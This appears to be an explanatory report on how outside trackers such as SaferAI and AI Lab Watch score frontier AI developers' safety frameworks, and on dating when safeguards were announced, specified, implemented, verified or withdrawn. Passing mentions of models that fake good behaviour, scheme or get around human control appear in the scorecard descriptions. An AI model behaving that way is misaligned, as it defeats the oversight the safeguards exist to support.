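# Measuring safeguard adoption across frontier AI developers with external trackers

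## What it means for a developer to have adopted a safeguard

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 many have promised governments and the public that they will use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to lower the risk of serious harm from an AI model. A few outside projects, known as trackers, record or score the developers' safety practices, mainly from public evidence. Readers can use the scores to compare developers at one moment, but it is harder to work out from the same evidence when each developer adopted a particular safeguard.

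Measuring adoption is difficult partly because "adopted" can mean different things. Suppose a developer promises in 2023 to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. In 2024 it publishes a policy describing a filter for this purpose, specifying which requests the filter blocks, on which products, and how capable a model must be before the filter becomes compulsory. In 2025 it releases a new model with a report stating that the filter is running. No outsider ever tests the filter. A press officer would probably date the adoption to 2023 and an engineer to 2025, while a strict auditor might refuse to give a date. They disagree about what adoption means, so more evidence about the filter would not settle the disagreement.

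### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of company document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

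Frameworks mostly describe what developers plan to do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes them as setting out tests and protections that developers "intend to implement" as their models grow more capable. Many of these are if-then commitments, under which the developer will apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. A developer can therefore have an excellent framework while many of its safeguards are not yet in use, because no model has reached the level that triggers them.

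A system card (or model card) is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It describes what the developer did, which is closer to what someone tracking adoption needs, but it covers only that model at that time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives an example of the problem this causes. In 2022 Anthropic described a practice of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention the practice, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it or tried it once and stopped.

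Both kinds of document are self-disclosure, meaning information that a developer chooses to release about itself and that outsiders cannot check. How much this matters depends on the safeguard. Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards by stage: training a model to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters when the model goes into a product, and monitoring its use after release. An outsider with an ordinary account can at least test a refusal or a filter, but nobody outside the company can see how well it guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, leaves out spending on weight security.

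### Five statuses

A record is more useful if it lists five statuses, each with its own date, instead of a single adoption date. The statuses are easy to tell apart in the example of a landlord and his smoke alarms.

In January a landlord tells his tenants that the building will get fire alarms, so the alarms are *announced*. In March he sends them a plan with the alarm model, the rooms and the fitting date. The alarms are now *specified*, because a tenant could check the building against the plan. In June he writes that the alarms are installed and working. That makes them *implemented*, though a tenant who can't get into the boiler room has only his letter as evidence. In September a fire inspector tests every alarm, and they are *verified*. The next spring the landlord removes the hallway alarms because of repeated false alarms, and their status becomes *withdrawn*.

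AI developers can take a long time to implement a safeguard after announcing it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. A tracker that used the summit date as the adoption date would have been wrong about those three developers for nearly six months.

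A single framework can contain both specified safeguards and safeguards that are only announced. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that many thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. An outsider has nothing to check in such wording, so a safeguard described this way counts only as announced.

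A safeguard counts as "implemented" only if the developer reports that it is in use. Bengio and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring for new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. These measures were for particular models, so a dated record should name the model as well as the company. A company that has a filter on its new flagship model may not have it on older ones.

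"Verified" means that an outsider has confirmed the safeguard, but some outsiders are more independent of the developer than others. In its 2026 survey of companies, the Future of Life Institute asked about the financial, governance and commercial ties between each developer and the people who test its models. Confirming that a safeguard exists is also easier than showing that it works well. An inspector who presses an alarm's test button confirms that it makes a noise, but not that it would wake a heavy sleeper.

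A safeguard counts as withdrawn if the developer weakens it or drops it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as developers that have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger lines. A developer can also withdraw a safeguard before it takes effect. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025.

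A safeguard may not reach these statuses in this order. For example, a developer may implement a safeguard a year before announcing it. The record for the filter in the opening example would list it as announced in 2023, specified in 2024 and reported as implemented in 2025, with the verified field blank. If the developer's report is true, the filter started running in 2025 at the latest. The evidence usually yields an adoption interval, the period between the last evidence that a safeguard was absent and the first evidence that it was present.

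### Who needs the dates

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. In a dispute over a violation, the wording in force on the day of the alleged breach would presumably matter a great deal. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet set criteria. An official checking a company's conduct against its framework also needs to know which version applied at the time.

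Dates also matter when comparing a developer with its peers. In negligence cases, common-law courts treat the usual practice of a trade as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care required. Regulators and auditors reason similarly when a company claims that a measure is impractical or premature. Stelling and colleagues argue that if a competitor has already committed to the measure, that is evidence against the claim. The evidence is stronger when more competitors have committed, but their commitments count only if they came before the conduct in question.

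The METR comparison comes close to providing such a count. Of the twelve frameworks, nine include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. These figures cover only what companies have written down, so a regulator would still have to find out when each company first wrote these provisions and whether it has followed them since.

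The figures also depend on which companies are included. Twenty companies had by then signed the international pledge to publish a framework, so the eight with halting conditions are two thirds of the publishers but 40% of the signatories. The count also goes out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the new version as a retreat from a commitment to pause unilaterally to merely considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. A count of developers that had promised to halt could therefore reasonably have been lower in March 2026 than in January.

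### The promises that trackers measure against

Two sets of voluntary commitments recur in the trackers' work because they are the closest thing to a common list of what developers said they would do.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the earlier set on 21 July 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they pledged to:

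- have their own staff and independent experts test AI systems before release;
- share information on risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
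- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies joined the commitments in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did next. It also changed the scope of the commitments. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so, read literally, it did not apply to a company whose new model only caught up with its rivals. The September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

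The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight commitments under three headings. To manage risk, the companies undertook to assess it throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which it would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, follow stated procedures if a model crossed one, and keep improving at all of this. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. The other two headings are accountability (assigning roles and resources inside the company) and transparency (publishing how they carry out the other commitments and explaining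 what part outsiders play). The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, a deadline that the White House list lacked.

The Seoul text repeats the eight White House pledges almost item for item as "current best practices". All seven companies that made the White House pledges in July 2023 signed again in Seoul, so each has two announcement dates for the same safeguards. A tracker should record the earlier date, unless the wording changed enough to make it a different promise.

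### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table sets the main kinds of public evidence against the most that each can support.

| Evidence | At best, it establishes | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Specified, from the date of publication | Whether the developer follows it |
| System card | Implemented for one model at release, on the developer's word | Whether the practice continued |
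| Survey answers | Implemented at the time of the answer, on the developer's word | The practice of companies that did not reply |
| Press reports | A safeguard was missing, late or withdrawn at a given time | Details that the reporters' sources did not know |
| Outside tests | Verified for the model and date of the test | Later versions, and measures inside the company |
| Incident reports | A safeguard failed or was absent on a given day | How often it works when nothing goes wrong |
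| Audits | Verified, including practices inside the company | Whatever the auditor did not see |

The upper rows have far more entries than the last. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a developer that has good practices but documents them poorly from one that documents good practices but doesn't follow them, a limitation Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own ratings.

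A dated record should mark a safeguard "unknown" when evidence is missing, and "absent" only when somebody has positive evidence of absence. Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit on a point when they found no adequate document from the company itself, but they acknowledge that it may have kept the promise without publishing anything. Only one of the eight White House pledges, the one on public reporting, required signatories to publish. Wang and colleagues add that companies often remove old documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep, so the earliest evidence of a safeguard may be the first to disappear. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not, but this isn't evidence that it dropped any safeguard.

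Three trackers do most of the regular scoring. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, rates the text of published safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, uses the wider public record to assess what companies are doing about extreme risks. For the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies using public documents, journalism, outside tests and the company survey.

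## Ratings of published safety frameworks: SaferAI

For SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against the same 65 criteria. The frameworks come from the five best-known developers, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the AI start-ups Cohere and Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

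The researchers gave no credit for anything outside the frameworks, such as system cards or research papers. (*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, which were marks out of five and drew on all public documents, so the two sets of scores don't form one series.) The narrow scope makes the scores easy to date, because each is based on particular sentences in a framework version with a known publication date. But a framework can show at most that a developer has specified a safeguard.

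### From a sentence in a framework to a score

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the overall score:

- **Risk identification** covers which dangers the developer looks for, whether it searches for new ones, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the developer will accept and what measurable signs would tell it that a model needs more protection.
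- **Risk treatment** covers the protections themselves and the monitoring that would reveal whether they still work.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues call the result an aspirational benchmark, so a low score means a framework is far from what a mature industry would write, but not necessarily that it is poor by the standards of AI companies.

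On each criterion a framework receives one of seven scores:

| Score | What the researchers found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of a plan, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
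| 100% | The highest standard in every respect |

The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish practices a company never mentions from those it mentions in passing.

SaferAI's own descriptions of these steps are a little misleading. They refer to "evidence of partial implementation" at 50% and exemplary implementation at 100%, although the researchers looked only at documents. A company could in principle score 100% on the day it published its framework, before carrying out any of it. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier round of the ratings, mistakenly explained 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion.

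One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, checking that similar passages from different companies had received similar marks. SaferAI rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, usually with the relevant quotations and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations total more than 100,000 words and cover frameworks that total a little over 100 pages.

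Amazon's score for covering the known risks shows how this works. The checklist for the criterion names the main dangers in the research literature:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- manipulation of people;
- AI that automates AI research;
- loss of human control over AI.

A framework gets more credit if it breaks loss of control into parts or explains how the company chose its list of risks. Amazon's framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but nothing on manipulation or loss of control. The researchers considered this partial coverage and gave it 25%. Google DeepMind's framework received 75% because it also covers manipulation and has a separate category for models that reason about how to get around human control.

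Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, readers can also find mistakes that the score alone wouldn't reveal. The explanation of Amazon's score of 25 lists nuclear and radiological risks among the omissions, but Amazon's weapons threshold names both. Correcting this might not change the score, since the other two omissions are real.

Amazon's 25% then goes through several rounds of averaging. Its framework gives no reasons for leaving risks out, which earns 0% on a companion criterion of equal weight, so the pair averages 13% after rounding. That pair makes up 40% of risk identification. Amazon's 10% for finding unknown risks makes up 20%, and its 11% for modelling how risks could unfold makes up the remaining 40%. The result is 11% for the whole dimension. The last step is a plain average of the four dimensions. For Anthropic, the highest scorer, these are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which gives:

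(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34%

A criterion's share of the overall score is the product of the weights at each level. Coverage of known risks counts for half of 40% of a quarter, or 5% of the overall score. The commitment to stop development when protections fall short counts for 3.25%. Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion for version 2.2 of its framework, the version in the study. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the next version. If the new version scored zero on this criterion, that change alone would lower Anthropic's total by only about 1.6 percentage points.

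A promise to let outside testers publish their findings without interference adds even less to the overall score, under a fifth of a percentage point. All twelve developers scored 0% on this criterion. If one made the promise, its overall score would probably look the same after rounding. Tracking adoption therefore requires looking at the individual criteria, because overall scores can hide both a major retreat and the first adoption of an important commitment.

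### How wording affects the score

Stelling and colleagues score discretionary wording lower, so a company that writes "we may consider" pausing gets less credit than one that writes "we will" pause. They argue that a framework should settle in advance what the company will do, so that its staff, regulators and the public can check whether it does. On some criteria, a company can make up for loose wording by having an outside auditor check its practice.

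SaferAI doesn't deduct a fixed amount for "may", however, so its scores don't show how firm a commitment is. For example, it gave OpenAI and xAI the same score, 50%, for their commitments on halting development. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of models that reach its critical threshold, but doesn't address withdrawing a model that is already in use. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's commitment is firm but incomplete, whereas xAI's leaves the decision almost entirely to xAI. A record using the five statuses would list OpenAI's commitment to halt as specified and xAI's as only announced.

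The same scores also show that the number of developers that have adopted a safeguard depends on what counts as adoption. Of the twelve frameworks, eleven received at least some credit for a halting policy, nine scored 25% or more, four scored 50%, and none scored higher. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records only whether a framework contains conditions for halting, and counts eight that do. None of these figures is wrong, but anyone who quotes one should say how much a company had to write to be counted.

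### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues wanted to know how well a company could score without inventing anything new. They imagined a developer that copied the best available provision on every criterion and called its score the peer ceiling. The formula differs from the one for an ordinary score in only one place:

- Developer's score = sum over all criteria of (weight × that developer's score)
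- Peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × the highest score of any developer)

The decision-making part of governance is small enough to work through. It has four criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Highest score | Who achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every risk | 75% | Microsoft |
| A management committee for risk | 90% | G42 |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% | Six developers |
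| Procedures for incidents | 75% | NVIDIA |

These four scores average 79%. G42, the highest-scoring real company on decision-making, gets 54% because it has the committee but names no risk owners. Repeating the exercise for all 65 criteria gives ceilings of 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% for the four dimensions, with an average of 54%.

The median developer scores 18%, a third of the ceiling, and even Anthropic scores 20 points below the ceiling. These gaps are evidence that some developers' frameworks contain many provisions that others have not adopted.

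This evidence has limits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to promise a lot, because they are less likely to have to act on it soon. For example, it is easier for a company to promise to stop training at a dangerous level of capability if its models are far from that level.

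The ceiling also describes a collection of paragraphs from different frameworks rather than a working safety programme. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, G42's governance board, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Naver's arrangement in which the board takes the final decision each have a sensible role in their own company, but a company that adopted all four could be left unsure which was in charge. Nobody has tested the combination, and the formula adds up the marks without accounting for such conflicts.

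The ceiling is probably a little too high, because each score involves some judgement and taking the highest of twelve tends to select scores where the researchers were generous. Adding another company to the study cannot lower the ceiling, however bad that company's framework is, but a single excellent paragraph in the new framework could raise it even if no other company improved. The median is therefore more informative about adoption. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes an earlier version of SaferAI's ratings site, where the ceiling was 53% and the top score 35%, so neither has moved much.

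SaferAI also has a disclosed conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall, with 24%, and is the only developer with the top score on several criteria, including the management risk committee and external audits. A developer has an obvious advantage when its rater helps write its framework, even if the rating is fair. Excluding G42 lowers the governance ceiling from 75% to about 70% and the overall ceiling from 54% to about 52%, while the median stays at 18%. The main finding still holds, but G42's own rank deserves less trust than the others.

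### What the twelve frameworks contain

| Dimension | Median | Highest developer | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 22 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 55 points |

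Governance has by far the largest gap. Only G42 has a dedicated risk committee at management level, and only Anthropic describes a senior officer whose main job is to oversee its framework. OpenAI and Naver score 90% for oversight by a board committee, while no other company scores above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audit. External audit is more common. Anthropic commits to an external review about once a year, but the review is limited to whether the company followed its procedures and need not assess whether they kept people safe.

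Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be an adoption problem, because the practices exist but AI companies haven't taken them up. Risk analysis may be different, because its ceiling is only 39%. No developer states its acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity, as an engineer might by saying that a dam should fail less than once in ten thousand years. No developer scores above 10% for quantifying how well a filter must work, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed. Developers have little to copy here, and the methods may not exist yet.

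This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. The highest scores would also be low if companies knew how to set numerical limits but preferred not to publish them because critics could then hold them to the numbers.

In risk treatment, developers write much more precisely about protecting a model's weights than about preventing misuse of the finished product. The highest scores are 74% for protecting weights and 40% for preventing misuse. Amazon scored the 74%, with nearly three pages on security that include the encryption standards it uses. On misuse, the best frameworks describe the protections for some levels of capability and leave others vague. Scores are lowest for measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind write about research they intend to do, and OpenAI lists properties that a safe model should have, but an outsider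 couldn't use any of this to check whether a safeguard was in place.

Scores for finding unknown risks are close to zero. The researchers looked for a commitment to search each frontier model for dangers that nobody had listed in advance, with enough time, access and expertise. Nine developers scored 0%. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA received up to 10% because they hint that testers might find something new. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet of earlier scores for five developers on much the same criteria, has similarly low results, with OpenAI at 3% and the other four at 0%.

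OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, though the company later removed it, so developers can write such a commitment. The 0% scores don't show that no developer does this work, since a developer may do open-ended red-teaming, as Anthropic did in 2022, without mentioning it in its framework. A dated record should list a 0% as "not specified in this version" and leave open whether the developer does the work in practice.

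### How well the scores track what companies do

The scores cannot distinguish a company that documents its good practices poorly from one that ignores the practices it documents. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Public ratings might even make the problem worse, because a company can raise its score by writing a better framework without changing its practices.

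Stelling and colleagues respond to the concern about poor documentation by saying that they chose practices developers should document publicly. If a company keeps its policy for halting development secret, regulators and the public cannot hold the company to it, so the framework fails to serve one of its purposes. Detailed promises may expose the company to legal liability, but the researchers regard that as part of accountability.

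This is a good answer for halting policies, audits and who makes decisions, but it is less convincing for security, where some secrecy has a purpose. OpenAI scored 10% for its security thresholds because it doesn't state what level of protection would be sufficient. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI has no such level or is withholding it to avoid helping attackers. The answer justifies low marks for poor documentation, but it doesn't help establish when a company started a practice.

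The ratings are also limited because the researchers check whether a developer has made a commitment without judging its quality. A developer can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. It can also promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who has little expertise or strongly wants to be hired again. To detect such weaknesses, the researchers would need internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform. They also reward detail, so a long account of a mediocre process can score higher than a short account of a good one.

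The ratings also depend on the researchers' judgement. They acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable people could disagree about a passage. The two reviewers started from a colleague's scores, which is a weaker check than having two people score the same text separately and comparing the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, published in July 2025, gives earlier scores for the same criteria. By the final study, OpenAI's score for incident procedures had fallen from 50% to 25%, and its score for deciding whether to proceed with a model had risen from 50% to 75%. Meta's score for risk identification overall had fallen from 33% to 23%. But Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. Most likely, the researchers reread the same passages and changed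 their minds, as they say they did when they rechecked the others for consistency because of a new framework.

Many of these changes cancel out. Over the same period, Anthropic's governance score went from 48% to 49%, OpenAI's went from 38% to 35%, and Meta's stayed at 15%. But someone who saw only the two scores for OpenAI's incident procedures could easily conclude that the company withdrew half of a safeguard in the second half of 2025.

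SaferAI's quotations are therefore more useful than its percentages for dating changes in safeguards. If a score changes, the first step is to compare the passages behind it in the two versions of the framework. If the wording is new, the developer had specified or weakened the safeguard by the date the later version was published. If the wording is the same, the new score is not evidence of a change at the company.

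## A scorecard drawn from the wider public record: AI Lab Watch

For AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman listed actions that he thought developers should take against extreme risks, then searched everything the companies had made public for signs that they were taking them. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, ignored anything a developer published outside its safety framework. Stein-Perlman launched the project in April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

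### The scores for July 2025

The rebuilt scorecard sorts the actions into seven categories:

- **Risk assessment:** testing models for dangerous capabilities and preparing to check whether they behave well when the stakes are high.
- **Scheming risk prevention:** preparing for models that fake good behaviour and get around safety measures to gain power.
- **Boosting safety research:** doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and giving outside researchers deep access to models.
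- **Misuse prevention:** preparing to stop catastrophic misuse by customers who reach a model through an API, the connection between their software and a model on the developer's computers.
- **Preparation for extreme security:** getting ready to protect model weights and code even from the most capable hacking organisations in the world.
- **Sharing risk information:** telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities.
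- **Planning:** preparing for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

The scores below come from a copy of AI Lab Watch's front page dated 20 July 2025, with information up to 13 July.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
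| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

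Anthropic's total is the sum of each category score multiplied by its weight:

(0.27 × 44) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.14 × 68) + (0.12 × 12) + (0.12 × 3) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.06 × 14) = 27.47, or 27%

Anthropic's lead comes mostly from risk assessment and research, which supply 21.4 of its 27.5 points. The three categories closest to working safeguards against a scheming model, a malicious customer and a thief carry 45% of the weight, but Anthropic gets only 2.4 points from them. The scores in those categories are a better guide to its filters and security than the total.

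The category weights have only a modest effect on the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 25.6% (179 ÷ 7) and Google DeepMind 20.1% (141 ÷ 7), narrowing the gap by about a point. Google DeepMind scores higher on planning, but planning would have to count for about 39% of the total, instead of 6%, for the two companies to tie.

The order lower in the table depends more on the weights. Meta beats xAI by 5% to 3% with the published weights, but they tie at 4.4% with equal weights. Nearly all of Meta's score comes from research and nearly all of xAI's from sharing information, so their ranking depends on which of these a reader values more. The criteria within each category are also weighted, and recalculating the totals doesn't test those weights.

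### What a wider search finds

A developer doesn't need a safety framework to appear on the scorecard. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is not among SaferAI's twelve companies, but Stein-Perlman still gave it 8% for research. He also gave xAI credit for sharing information about risks but almost none for assessing them, though a safety framework might well discuss both in the same paragraph.

Some of this evidence is unusually easy to date because the scorecard rewards the act of publishing. When a developer publishes safety research or discloses an incident to the public, the publication date is the date of the practice. But research is weak evidence for any other safeguard. A paper on a new way to catch scheming models shows that the company has studied the method, but the company may never have used it on a model it sells.

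The wider search also requires more judgment from the assessor. Stein-Perlman had to decide how much weight to give a research paper relative to a paragraph in a system card, and he acknowledges that his scores and weights are "largely judgment calls". He writes on AI Lab Watch's front page, "I endorse the words more than the numbers".

Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), where he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why, in that case, it displayed so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers said that they helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise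 be a huge amount of prose.

The designer's defence is a good one for readers who are browsing. But like SaferAI's percentages, the score is a weak guide to when a developer adopted a safeguard, since it can change simply because the assessor has changed his mind.

### The objections at the launch

A commenter who posts as Dan H made the most detailed criticism of the original scorecard. He objected that it gave points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. He also objected that it gave a developer twice as many points for having somebody work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) as for red-teaming, even if the developer didn't use scalable oversight on the large models it trained and released.

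But Dan H sometimes gave weight to promises. He was surprised that Microsoft scored 1% on risk assessment, because he thought that a company that had signed the White House commitments must be checking for the hazards they list. He also wanted OpenAI to get more credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

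Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge was smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of its total by July 2027. Dan H answered that he had heard OpenAI employees outside the team complain that the team had too much computing power. His account is better evidence than the pledge because it concerns what OpenAI did, but nobody else can check it. OpenAI has since disbanded the team.

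This objection matters for dating adoption. In a record with five statuses, the pledge counts as announced in July 2023 but never as specified, because OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had. A scorecard that awards points for the pledge mixes an announced safeguard with implemented ones, and readers can't tell from the total which points came from which.

Another commenter objected that the scorecard demanded particular countermeasures immediately, although a developer whose models pose little risk might reasonably wait if it has a credible plan. Stein-Perlman agreed and suggested, for instance, that a developer should get credit either for checking its customers' identities or for showing that it was ready to start and naming the capability level at which it would. The commenter then worried that companies could collect points just by saying they would act, and wanted a real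 demonstration for security.

Stein-Perlman's suggestion is fair to a cautious company whose models are still weak. But it would make the scorecard a worse source of dates, because a company with only a plan would get the same mark as one with a working safeguard.

People can disagree even about whether a company made a promise. When a reader brought up the UK AI Safety Institute's lack of access, Stein-Perlman replied that he suspected Politico was wrong and that the companies had never committed to giving the institute early access. If he was right, they did not announce that safeguard at the Bletchley summit.

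On priorities, Dan H complained that a site about "extreme risks" focused mainly on one of them, AI systems that escape human control, and gave too little weight to biological weapons. The rebuilt version still gives scheming a weight of 21% and misuse 12%. Stein-Perlman defended roughly this order in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), arguing that developers largely know how to prevent misuse through an API but are much less prepared for misaligned models and stolen weights.

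The totals depend little on which risks are considered largest, a disagreement a scorecard won't settle. Swapping the two weights would raise Anthropic from 27.5% to 28.3%, lower Google DeepMind from 21.0% to 20.7%, and change no dates. The choice of criteria matters more than their weights, because an assessor who never looks for a safeguard leaves no record of when it was missing. Dan H pointed out that the original version gave no credit for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, and none of the seven categories in the rebuilt version is about governance, which makes up a quarter of SaferAI's score.

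On security, Dan H thought the scores might even be backwards. He argued that Google and other large technology companies have spent many years protecting valuable assets, while Anthropic and OpenAI are start-ups. For example, he said Google used Yubikeys, small physical keys that staff need to log in, and other companies didn't use them reliably. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but said this was hard to capture with objective criteria from public information, and asked for suggestions. Dan H was unsure what a good checklist would contain.

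They agreed about Google but still couldn't produce a score that reflected it. The rebuilt scorecard avoids part of the problem by measuring how well developers are preparing for the strongest attackers, and no developer scores above 5%. Microsoft scores 0%, which is compatible with excellent everyday security. The most important objection for adoption dates is that the public record can lag behind practice, since Google may have adopted a measure years before anyone wrote about it.

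### Checking the companies' conclusions

Stein-Perlman announced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on the same day as the rebuilt scorecard. The site examined developers' tests of their own models for dangerous capabilities. In his launch post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he called it approximately the only analysis of those tests that he knew of. His main argument, set out two weeks later in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), was that developers published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

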